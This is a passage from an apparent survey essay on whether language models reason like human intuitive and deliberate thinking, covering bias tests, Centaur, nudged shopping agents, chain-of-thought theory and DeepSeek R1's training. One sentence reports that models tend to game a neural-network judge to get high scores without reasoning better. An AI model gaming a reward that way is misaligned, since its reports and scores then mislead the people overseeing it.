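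Whatever the cause, the more accurate model was less like people here. Between davinci-003 and ChatGPT-4, the share of correct answers rose from 5% to 96%, and the gap from the human share of 38% grew from 33 to 58 percentage points. A model between the two might have matched the human share, but developers had no reason to stop there because their customers want correct answers. Someone who needed to simulate the public in 2023 would have done better with davinci-003, although even that model made more errors than people did.

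Later models have mostly kept to this pattern. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that advanced models beat people on tests like Frederick's and on most tests of cognitive bias. In *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), models had to play a varied group of people. On one version of the test, real people gave the tempting wrong answer 41% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every question correctly in all four of its runs, even though playing those people convincingly required mistakes.

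### Beliefs that interfere with logic

Many people accept this argument: all students read, some people who read also write essays, therefore some students write essays. It is invalid, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. If we replace "write essays" with "are professors", the logic stays the same, but people are much less likely to accept the argument. Psychologists call this a content effect, in which people reason better when logic agrees with their beliefs. In a classic experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. Results like this were a large part of why psychologists proposed two systems of thinking.

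Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave three kinds of new problems to people and to models that included Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. The easiest kind needed a single inference, such as concluding that seas are smaller than puddles if puddles are bigger than seas. People and models both did well on these, and the content made no detectable difference to their accuracy. On arguments like the one about students, both did much better when belief and logic agreed, and their usual mistake was to call an argument valid because its conclusion was believable. Models also tended to have trouble with the same individual arguments as people, and to be more confident in their answers on the problems that people solved faster.

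The third kind was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. People must choose which two cards to turn over to check the rule. The correct choice is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 3 could break it. Most people choose D and 3, but they do better if the rule is about something familiar, such as a minimum drinking age.

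As a group, people were not reliably better than chance on this task. Only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules, and even they did not beat it on the arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than people and gained even more from realistic rules. People's typical mistake was to pick the two cards that the rule mentions. Models did this less often and more often picked a card that has no bearing on the rule, such as the F. Average accuracy alone would show a human-like content effect but not this difference in mistakes.

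Lampinen and colleagues consider two explanations for the content effects. Models may copy mistakes that people made in the training text, or people and models may each have learned that believable things are usually true, which makes believability a good shortcut. The difference matters for the conjecture because models that copy people's mistakes are imitating human System 1. If the second explanation is right, any system that learned from text about the real world would develop a similar bias, and should lose it once training rewards strict logic.

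More recent tests fit the second explanation somewhat better, because the bias varies widely between models that learned from similar text. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) measured the bias as accuracy when logic and belief agree minus accuracy when they conflict. It averaged 10.8 percentage points across 14 models. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 35.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 100% to 98.6%. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, since the much larger Llama 3.3 70B still lost 31.6 points. Neither does training in step-by-step reasoning, since a "thinking" version of Qwen3-Next lost 28.0 points.

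Belief-driven errors have lasted longer than the errors on Frederick's problems. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites studies that also found belief-driven errors in other kinds of logical inference. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models withdraw a conclusion when given an exception to it. In 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, the models showed a statistically significant bias towards their prior beliefs, though a thinking mode suppressed the bias in one Qwen model.

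### Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments

The models discussed so far picked up human habits as a by-product of learning to predict text. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a model specifically to predict what people do in experiments, so it should be more likely than other language models to capture quick human judgement.

The training data, called Psych-101, covers 160 experiments with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million responses. Binz and colleagues rewrote every experiment as text. For a gambling task, the text gives the instructions and then, round by round, which machine the participant chose and what it paid. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on these transcripts, meaning that they continued its training on a narrower kind of text. They trained an adapter, a comparatively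 small set of additional weights, and left the original weights unchanged.

To test Centaur, they kept the transcripts of some participants out of the training data. The score for such a participant is the average

−(1/N) × Σ log P(choice t | transcript up to choice t)

over the participant's *N* choices, and lower is better. A model that always gives each of two options a probability of one half scores 0.69. By this measure, Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama and better than the models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. It also did well when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a task, altered its structure, or moved to a kind of task that was missing from the training data.

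Binz and colleagues proposed Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, a single account of how the mind works across all kinds of tasks. They argued that its success in reproducing human behaviour so widely suggests some similarity between its mechanisms and those of human thought. They also reported that its internal representations became more aligned with people during training.

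*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that regularities hidden in the dataset may explain part of Centaur's success. For example, a participant who has chosen the left-hand machine nine times in a row will probably choose it again, and a model can learn to predict this without representing anything about why people stick with a machine. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) credits Centaur and Psych-101 with bringing many experiments into one format and with providing a general method that spares researchers from designing a new model for every task. As its subtitle indicates, it objects to treating prediction as explanation.

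This complaint is serious for a theory of the mind, but less so for the conjecture, which only requires good imitation. A bigger problem for the conjecture is that the score measures prediction one choice at a time. At every step, Centaur is given what the participant actually did up to that point, so after a wrong prediction it still continues from the participant's real choice. When Centaur simulates a participant from beginning to end, it has only its own earlier choices to go on, and small departures from human behaviour can add up. A model may therefore predict individual choices well and still behave quite unlike a person when it acts alone.

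### The average, the spread and the individual

A simulation of people can be accurate at three levels. Suppose that 55% of a population makes the tempting error on each of three problems. A simulation matches the *average* if 55% of its answers are tempting errors. It matches the *spread* if the scores of its simulated people vary as real scores do. For example, if the same 55% of real people make the error every time, but each simulated person has an independent 55% chance of making it on each problem, only 17% of the simulated people will get all three wrong. To match an *individual*, a simulation must reproduce one person's combination of answers and habits.

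Models reproduce average judgements most easily, particularly for opinions that people often write down. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* asked ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 to rate intuitive and deliberate decisions on an 11-point scale, 240 times each. Their average ratings differed from people's by only 0.62 and 0.44 points, respectively. ChatGPT-4 therefore rates deliberation much as people do, even though it makes almost none of the errors that people make when they don't deliberate.

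In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answer on one version of Frederick's test 33.3% of the time, the same as people's rate after the researchers adjusted for familiarity with the questions. The same items were also hardest and easiest for both. But the average is misleading, because half of the model's simulated people got full marks and the other half made all the errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro gave the tempting answer less often than people did, and the difficulty of the questions affected them less.

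In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested all three levels. They compared 175 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur on a game in which an apprentice alchemist brews potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player freely picks one of six potions and then guesses its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. A surprise test at the end shows which recipes the player has learned.

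People tended to try different potions, learn the recipes gradually and then cycle through them again as if rehearsing. They successfully brewed their chosen potion in 40% of rounds and got 64% right on the surprise test, with large differences between individuals. GPT-5 and Qwen brewed successfully more often than people but did worse on the surprise test, because they tended to find a recipe that worked and repeat it. Most models also favoured the first potion on the list, which people didn't. Many people tried possible recipes in the order the ingredients appeared on screen, and no model did this to a similar extent.

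Centaur did worse than people in the game and switched potions more often. It chose easy potions about as often as people on average, but its runs didn't vary the way people do. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people overall. It matched the average and spread of how often people chose easy potions, but it learned the recipes better than people did, and with less variation.

To test the match with individuals, Molinaro and colleagues combined their measures of behaviour and found the person most similar to each run of a model, then did the same for each real participant. Runs of every model, including Centaur, were further from their nearest human than people were from theirs, so the models weren't behaving like unusual people either. Asking the models to play student participants or letting them reason before choosing did little to help.

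This is strong evidence that these models are poor stand-ins for people who set their own goals, but weaker evidence about System 1, because players could take as long as they liked and some used careful strategies. The models also read a text version of the game that people had played on a screen. Molinaro and colleagues checked whether this mattered by connecting GPT-5.4 directly to the original game, and reached the same conclusions.

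Clicking on a web page is closer to a quick judgement. Designers often run first-click tests, in which they show people a picture of a page, give them a task such as buying a membership, and record where they click first. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 simulate 12 such studies from real design work, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks. The distribution of simulated clicks differed significantly from that of the real clicks in 53% of tasks. Neither random settings that should have produced more variety nor descriptions of the participants made the simulated clicks more like the real ones.

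All three authors work for UXtweak, which sells software for testing designs on real users, so they have a commercial reason to find simulated users lacking. They also drew the tests from the company's own customers. Still, a designer relying on the simulation wouldn't know in advance which tasks were in the 53%.

### Invented words and associations

People have intuitions about what made-up words mean. Italian speakers will pick one if asked whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" seems closer in meaning to the Italian word for alcoholism, though they may find it hard to say why. This is close to a pure case of System 1 thinking, because they can't reason their way to an answer.

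*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of five language models with those of 60 Italian speakers on 50 such choices. It also tested fastText, a much simpler program that represents a word by the short strings of letters in it. FastText matched people's individual choices 66.3% of the time. The language models matched them between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Only one result was clearly better than guessing, and it came from Minerva, a small model trained mainly on Italian and English text.

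People also often disagreed with one another, splitting about 71 to 29 on a pair with the average amount of disagreement. Even a program that always picked the more popular answer would therefore match a given person's answer only about 71% of the time. FastText came fairly close to this limit, but it had an advantage because the researchers who created the pairs had used it to choose one invented word that was related to the real word and one that wasn't.

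When the choice was reversed, with one invented word and two real ones, the larger models did about as well as fastText, and GPT-4o had the best result at 59.7%. Chen and colleagues suspect that tokens partly explain the difference. GPT-4o splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which preserves an Italian ending for small things, but it splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", which probably give it little to build a meaning from. Unlike a person, who hears familiar fragments wherever they occur in a word, a model depends on where its tokenizer splits it. These models were no longer new in 2026, and later ones may do better.

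Free association is another task that people do without thinking. Someone who hears "doctor" may answer "sick" or "hospital". In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) modelled System 1 as a network of about 12,000 words linked by such associations. For System 2, they built one network linking each word to the words in its dictionary definition and another linking it to its synonyms, opposites and the categories above and below it. They built all three networks separately from human data, Mistral 7B's answers and Llama 3.1 8B's answers.

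The three networks built from human data were distinct enough that merging them lost information, but some of the models' networks were redundant. Gender stereotypes were weaker in the two human System 2 networks, but had no consistent relation to the type of network in the models' data. Abramski and colleagues conclude that models lack some human knowledge about categories, and that whatever restrains bias in people works differently in models.

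The comparison is uneven because each model produced all three of its own networks, while the human networks came from different sources. Thousands of ordinary people supplied the human associations in an experiment, but the human definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference work compiled by specialists. Some of the extra distinctness among the human networks may simply reflect the difference between ordinary people and lexicographers. Both models were also small, and the results may not carry over to large ones.

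### Nudges, and models that choose without writing

A nudge makes people more likely to pick one option by changing how the choice is presented, without removing any options. Researchers sort nudges by whether they act on automatic or reflective thinking. Preselecting an option acts on automatic thinking, because people leave the selection as it is. Labelling a product as liked by other customers acts on reflective thinking, because the label affects only people who read and consider it. If a model's quick answers are like System 1 and its written reasoning is like System 2, more reasoning should weaken the effect of preselection and may strengthen the effect of the label.

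In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested how susceptible six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were to nudges. Each of 3,600 agents bought groceries in a simulated online shop by operating the page itself, choosing between two products in each of six categories. In some runs one product in each pair was preselected, in others one had a label about customer satisfaction, and in the rest there was no nudge. Half of the agents answered without reasoning, and half used a high reasoning setting.

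With high reasoning, the share that kept the preselected product fell from 92% to 86%, and the share that followed the label rose from 96% to 98%. Both changes were modest and in the predicted direction. Reasoning weakened the effect of preselection mainly in the companies' flagship models, and strengthened the effect of the label mainly in their smaller ones.

Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirects an agent's susceptibility to nudges without removing it. The results support this, but the two nudges are very different tests of rationality. The label said that the product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. An agent with no other reason to prefer either product, and no reason to distrust the shop, should follow the label. Keeping a product only because somebody has already ticked it is harder to defend, and the agents still did so 86% of the time after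 reasoning at length.

Some of the same researchers then tried the experiment on decision models, which are among the fast, specialised models that Roitman calls System 1 models. A decision model reads the situation and a list of options, then gives a probability for each option without writing any text. *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev from TypeSafe AI, Decision-1 from Microsoft and d1 from Liquid AI, with 600 shopping trips each. A trip took 5.8 seconds on average and cost about a tenth of a cent.

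| Share of choices for the target product | No nudge | Preselected | Satisfaction label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision models (range of the three) | 47–49% | 97.5–99.9% | 75–96% |
| Language model agents, no reasoning | | 92% | 96% |
| Language model agents, high reasoning | | 86% | 98% |

All three decision models responded more strongly to preselection than to the label, as dual-process theory predicts for purely automatic thinking. The language model agents responded more strongly to the label, even when they answered without reasoning. This counts somewhat against the idea that a language model without written reasoning is a System 1 thinker. However, the two experiments differed slightly in their instructions and software, and Kaltenpoth and colleagues don't treat them as a direct comparison.

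The decision models' results may also have a more mundane explanation. The models operated the shop by choosing one clickable item at a time. When a product is already selected, the task is nearly done, so a program with no preference between the two products can sensibly click through to the next category. Human shoppers also leave defaults alone, often to save effort or because they suspect that the default is a recommendation. The decision models may behave the same way without having anything like either motive. And when a preselection sways 99.9% of choices, those choices can reflect almost none of the differences between one shopper and another.

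## Writing out steps, and training models to do it well

When a model writes a result down, all its layers can work on that result again in the next forward pass. If a model has *L* layers and writes *T* tokens before it answers, the longest chain of computation can run through

L × (T + 1)

layers. For an 80-layer model that writes 500 tokens, this is 40,080. Each pass is as shallow as before, but the model can now spend more passes on a harder question.

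Writing out steps makes the five-cups problem easy. Suppose again that the ball starts in place 1 and the swaps are 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 5, and 3 with 4. The model writes where the ball is after each swap: 2, 4, 4, 3. To produce each number, it needs only the next swap and the last number it wrote. Attention can fetch both, and a few layers are enough to work out whether the swap moves the ball. The model can track a thousand swaps this way with no more layers than it needs for four. The narrow channel from the top of the stack to the bottom is wide enough here, because specifying one of five places takes only 2.3 bits.

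*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small transformers trained from scratch to combine rearrangements of five items. One group of networks learned only from the final answers. A second group also received the correct running results as training targets, but could not write them down and read them back. The third group wrote the running results out. Only the third group solved the task well, while the others mostly stayed near 20%, the rate for guessing among five items. Since the second group was trained on the same information as the third, the difference has to come from reading the results back in. The third group's advantage was largest in shallow networks.

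The tokens also have to contain something useful. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues discuss, researchers prompted a model to write a row of dots as long as its reasoning would have been. The model did no better than when it answered directly.

### How much each extra step adds

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out which problems a fixed-depth transformer can solve if the number of steps it writes grows with the input length, *n*.

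| Steps written | What the network can solve | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Counting |
| About log *n* | At best slightly more | None known |
| About *n* | Whatever a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading of the input | The five cups |
| About *n*² | Some problems that seem to need a larger memory | Finding whether a route exists on a map of one-way streets |
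| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in such a number of steps | Systems of linear equations |

As with the results on single passes, the separations between these rows rest on unproved but widely believed conjectures.

Li and colleagues explain why a logarithmic number of steps adds so little. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a logarithmic chain has about ten tokens. If each is a yes or a no, only 1,024 different chains are possible. A machine that can do many things at once can try them all, instead of writing one chain in order, and keep the one in which every token follows correctly from the tokens before it. A chain of 1,000 such tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, far too many to try.

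For longer chains, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, by writing one token per step. A Turing machine moves along a tape of symbols, and at each step it reads a symbol, may replace it, and moves one place left or right. The transformer's output serves as the tape, with each token recording what the machine did in one step. To find the next symbol, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to locate the machine on the tape, then looks up the last change the machine made there.

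The proof assumes log precision, as before. It also assumes idealised attention, which spreads its weight evenly over the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest. Each position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself, and a layer may rescale a selected part of its input, where standard models rescale all of it. Merrill and Sabharwal need these last three assumptions only to show what transformers can do. The limits they prove hold without them.

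Li and colleagues reached a similar result under different assumptions. Their networks use numbers with a fixed count of digits, which is closer to real hardware. They showed that such a network can imitate any circuit of *T* logic gates by writing *T* tokens, one for each gate's output. However, the numbers that mark each position in the text also encode which gate comes next and which earlier results that gate needs. Part of the program is therefore built into these numbers, and each input length may need a different network.

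If there is no limit on the length of the chain, and the network writes a special token when it has finished, it can compute anything that any computer can, according to the survey of results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). But some problems don't allow a short chain. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) considers a single layer that must apply a function over and over, as when each person on a list points to another and the network has to follow the pointers. If the list has *n* entries, the layer needs a number of written steps at least proportional to

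√( n / (H × d × p) )

where *H* is the number of attention operations that run in parallel, *d* the length of the lists of numbers and *p* their precision. A list four times as long therefore doubles this minimum. Networks with more layers may manage with fewer steps.

Training on text alone has only partly found the weights that these theorems show to exist.

### Working that never reaches the page

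People noticed early that language models did better when they wrote out their working. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern's website, lists posts from 2020 by GPT-3 users who had found this. Some of them got the model to do arithmetic by having a fictional character talk through the sums. By 2022 researchers had found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question was often enough to get this improvement, so the models had some of this ability but didn't use it without prompting.

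This is largely because published text leaves out most of the thinking behind it. After "84 × 53 =" nearly every author writes 4,452 straight away, so a model that imitates such text has to attempt the product in one pass. Writing "84 × 50 is 4,200" first would usually be a worse prediction of the document.

False starts are even rarer in print than correct written-out steps, so a base model's training data contains few examples of someone making a mistake, noticing it and going back. The model also isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes, because in training it always continues from the author's words.

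Examples that people write to train assistants have the same fault. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a report on a reasoning model, found that these examples often leave out reflection and checking, and that training on them may keep a model from finding good strategies of its own.

Forum threads, worked solutions and lecture transcripts do contain plenty of written-out reasoning, and DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model's training data included a lot of it in mathematical text and code. Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers by OpenAI's models. A base model from 2024 was therefore probably trained on more written-out reasoning than GPT-3 was, some of it generated by other models.

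### Facts that never appear together

Supplying missing working is only one way that steps help. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give another, using the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's article on France names the capital, and its article on Paris describes the climate, but the article on France is unlikely to describe the climate of Paris. If a model first writes that the capital is Paris, it can use two connections that were common in its training data instead of the rare one it would need to answer at once.

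In general, if *A* affects *C* only through *B*, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

with the sum running over the possible values of *B*. Suppose that *B* is true in 90% of the cases where *A* is, and that *C* is true in 80% of cases with *B* and 10% of cases without it. Then *C* is true in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73% of cases with *A*. A model that never saw *A* and *C* together has had no chance to learn this number directly. But it can write down a value for *B*, predict *C* from that, and get close to 73% on average over several attempts.

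Prystawski and colleagues proved that using intermediate steps gives less biased estimates in a simple case, where the variables form a chain and training shows only neighbouring pairs. They then trained small language models on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables. Each training sample showed a cluster of variables that directly influenced one another, and 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together.

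When the models wrote out other variables first, they estimated the relationships in these pairs much better. They usually picked useful variables without help. The steps made little difference when the training samples showed nearly all the variables at once. They also didn't help models whose samples grouped variables that had little to do with each other, because those models had learned no reliable connections to combine. Direct answers were already almost perfect for pairs that had appeared together in the clusters.

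This benefit is different from that of extra depth. Their ten-layer network was already deep enough to combine two facts, but its training had never included that combination, so adding layers wouldn't necessarily have helped.

Written steps also reduce how much a model has to learn. A thousand facts can form about half a million pairs, and no training text covers them all. In the artificial worlds, one model saw only clusters of variables and wrote out steps. A model that saw the relevant variables together but answered directly needed over three times as much training to match it.

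### Rewarding correct answers

Developers can train a model to reason without giving it examples of good reasoning, by using reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They let the model write any steps and reward it when the answer is right. DeepSeek's R1 is no longer a leading model, but the company described its training in unusual detail.

DeepSeek trained a first version, called R1-Zero, from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base without showing it any worked examples. DeepSeek gave the model a short instruction to put its reasoning between two markers and then give its answer. In each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, with an initial limit of 32,768 tokens per response.

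A program then scored the responses. It compared mathematical answers with the known solutions and ran code against a set of tests. Responses also earned a reward for using the markers correctly. The content of the reasoning didn't affect the score. DeepSeek chose not to have another neural network judge the reasoning, because models tend to find ways to get high scores from such a judge without reasoning any better.

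The training method, called GRPO, compares each response with the others to the same question. If response *i* has reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) ÷ (their standard deviation)

Suppose four of the 16 responses are right and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 are wrong and get 0, ignoring the reward for the markers. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The method then makes the tokens of the right responses more probable and those of the wrong responses less probable. It limits the size of each change and discourages the model from drifting too far from a recent copy of itself. If all 16 responses are right, or all are wrong, their rewards don't differ, so the model learns almost nothing from the question.

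Over 10,400 such steps, the model's responses grew steadily longer, reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens per question. It checked its results more often and tried alternative methods. At one point in training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. An intermediate version stopped partway through an algebra problem, wrote that it was having an "aha moment", and restarted the problem.

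Training raised the share of correct answers on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%, a gain of about 62 percentage points. A very simple program around the model, which took a vote among several of its answers, added about 9 more points, bringing the share to 86.7%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the final R1 in several stages. It first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a more natural, conversational style, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected examples. After the conversational examples, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, a drop that DeepSeek blames on the small number of examples. The final model scored 79.8%. A reward for sticking to one language also slightly reduced accuracy. The reasoning is more readable because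 DeepSeek trained the model to write that way, and DeepSeek warns against taking its vivid style as a sign of human-like intelligence.

This method works only where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to verify automatically. It did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where each check takes a long time, and R1 was not much better there than the company's earlier model. Writing has no reliable checker. We should therefore be careful about inferring from R1's mathematical ability that this kind of training produces good deliberation about, say, whether to change careers.

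### New ability or greater reliability

If a question teaches the model something only when at least one of its responses is right, the training may be selecting from things the model could already do. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

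1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time. It scores 2% on average with one attempt per problem, but with 200 attempts it has a 98% chance of solving each one. Suppose a trained model solves seven of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other three. It scores 63% on average with one attempt and about 70% with many. The trained model is much more useful, though the base model can solve more of the problems given enough attempts.

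Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models with few attempts but worse with many. This held for several families of models, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The base models could also already write the reasoning that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do, but they found that distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, can go beyond that limit.

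Some of the base models' successes could be luck, since wrong reasoning can still lead to the right answer to a mathematics problem, and more attempts make this more likely. Luck can't easily explain the programming result, because a lucky guess will seldom pass a set of tests. The finding also fits fairly well with DeepSeek's own account, in which the base model could already produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out and improved the good ones. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists later papers whose titles suggest similar conclusions, such as *Reasoning With Sampling: Your Base Model Is Smarter Than You Think*.

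*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims, by contrast, that training can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum. This is plausible because a model learns nothing from a hard problem it never solves, but practice on easier problems may enable it to start solving the hard one and earning rewards from it. Networks that learned to plan within a single pass also got much further when their training problems gradually increased in difficulty. The limit that Yue and colleagues found may therefore come from the training methods they examined, not from reinforcement learning itself.

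The dispute matters less for the conjecture than it seems to. A base model that finds the answer once in 200 attempts is only useful with an outside program that runs it 200 times and recognises the right answer. After training, one attempt is often enough. Dearnaley thought agents couldn't keep going for long because they were inconsistent, so even if reinforcement learning only made existing abilities reliable, it would still supply the consistency he thought they lacked.

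### How much of the gain comes from longer chains

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning helps mainly because it lets models make good use of longer chains of thought. He compared a base model with a reasoning model made from it. Training somewhat improved the answers even with reasoning of the same length. But it also let the model write about 30 times as much before the extra text stopped helping, and this raised the score considerably more.

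Ord supported this with charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using about 100 times as much computing power to answer each question raised the score on a version of AIME from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. His rule of thumb is that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves results about as much as letting the model think three times as long.

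These figures are rough because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to estimate the scale. Nearly all his evidence on training also comes from one company. R1-Zero provides some independent support. When DeepSeek raised the limit on response length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 training steps, the model's responses became much longer and its score jumped at the same time.

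The two effects are hard to separate completely, however. A base model allowed to write 30 times as much would mostly ramble, and training makes the extra tokens useful. Ord accepts this, so his argument is best read as being about whether the added cost comes from training the model or from using it. He estimates that reinforcement learning added around 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. Writing 30 times as much makes every answer about 30 times as expensive, for as long as people use the model.

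A long chain may take even more compute, because the compute needed for attention grows faster than the length of the text. So Dearnaley's weaker claim, that scaffolding would at least reduce the compute needed for long deliberation, still holds now that there are reasoning models.

### What the conjecture loses

Ruthenis's stronger claim no longer fully holds. He had expected researchers to change the architecture before written reasoning got past the limits of such models, but R1-Zero has the same architecture as its base model. R1 also had no calculator, search engine or other tool, and the only software around it was the ordinary loop that generates text.

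By Evans and Stanovich's standard, R1's work on a competition problem is much closer to System 2 than to System 1, because later steps depend on results it wrote down earlier. Such models are no longer good mainly for fast thinking, at least in mathematics and programming. For problems that take a person minutes or a few hours, much of the deliberation that once needed outside prompting now happens within a single response. But a response of 65,536 tokens is still short compared with the record of a month's work, so the claim about "significant periods" remains open for longer periods of work.

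### Choosing when to think

Long reasoning is wasteful on easy questions and can do harm. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) made System 1-like and System 2-like versions of the same models to compare their strengths. They collected 2,000 questions based on ten well-known mental shortcuts. Each question had an intuitive answer and an analytical one, both designed to be valid. GPT-4o wrote most of the material from examples by cognitive scientists, who then revised about a fifth of the answers.

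The researchers trained one version of each model to prefer the intuitive answers and another to prefer the analytical ones, so both versions learned from exactly the same material. They also edited the two kinds of answer to nearly equal length, about 82 and 84 tokens on average. Otherwise the models might have learned only to write more or less. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B, with one of the two training methods they used:

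| Test (% correct) | Original | System 1 version | System 2 version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AddSub (addition and subtraction) | 82.5 | 80.8 | 89.9 |
| SingleEq (one-equation problems) | 90.7 | 77.2 | 94.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.4 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 67.6 | 68.2 | 60.9 |
| COM2SENSE (common sense) | 79.0 | 80.0 | 76.4 |

Ziabari and colleagues conclude that analytical models are better at arithmetic and intuitive ones at common sense. However, most of the gap on the common-sense tests comes from harm done by the analytical training. The System 1 version gained only about one point over the original Llama, while the System 2 version lost up to 6.7. Both models they trained were small, so a large reasoning model may not be harmed in the same way.

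When the researchers varied the proportions of the two kinds of training answers, accuracy changed gradually from one extreme to the other, with no sudden switch between the two kinds of thinking.

They also built a method for choosing between the two versions. Both answer the question, and a program measures how uncertain each was about its next token. It takes the average uncertainty and how much this varied over the answer, scales both so that the two versions are comparable, and computes

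R = w × (average uncertainty) + (1 − w) × (variation), with w below one half

A program picks the answer with the lower *R*. Ziabari and colleagues report that this combination beat the individual models on nearly all the tests. But it can't save computation, because it runs both models to the end before choosing. It is also a scaffold, since the program that chooses is outside both models.

R1 adjusts its response length on its own, writing less on simple problems and more on complex ones, although DeepSeek found that it still overthinks some easy questions. One likely reason is that GRPO rewards a correct response as a whole, including any unnecessary steps.

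Researchers are still working on how to teach models both when to reason and for how long, which *When2Think* (2026) aims to do. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) treats every paragraph break in a chain of thought as a point where the model could stop. It looks for breaks where the reasoning already supports the answer, has the model write shorter correct endings from there, and trains it to prefer those endings.

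## Whether model deliberation resembles human deliberation

R1 writes more on hard problems than on easy ones, and people also take longer over hard problems. Their effort could be similar in this way even if they think very differently. Two students may each work on a geometry problem for ten minutes, one using algebra and the other a ruler, and reach different answers. We therefore have to compare effort, steps, and answers separately to find out whether a model deliberates like a person.

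### Tokens and seconds

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues gave R1 and human volunteers the same problems in seven tasks. The tasks were sums in digits, sums in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning (working out how things are ordered from a few comparisons), intuitive judgements about causes, and ARC puzzles, which involve inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. The researchers timed the people and counted the tokens in the model's chain of thought. They didn't time the model because, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, its speed depends more on the hardware than on the effort a problem takes.

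Within a task, problems that took people longer also tended to take the model more tokens. The correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 depending on the task and averaged 0.57, which means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in people's times. Across tasks, the correlation between people's average times and the model's average token counts was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least effort and ARC puzzles the most, for both people and the model. Five other open reasoning models gave similar results.

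The 0.97 correlation is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only seven points, and the tasks differ so much in difficulty that almost any sensible measure of effort would rank a sum below a grid puzzle. The correlations within tasks are more informative because they depend on whether the model spends more effort on the harder of two similar problems.

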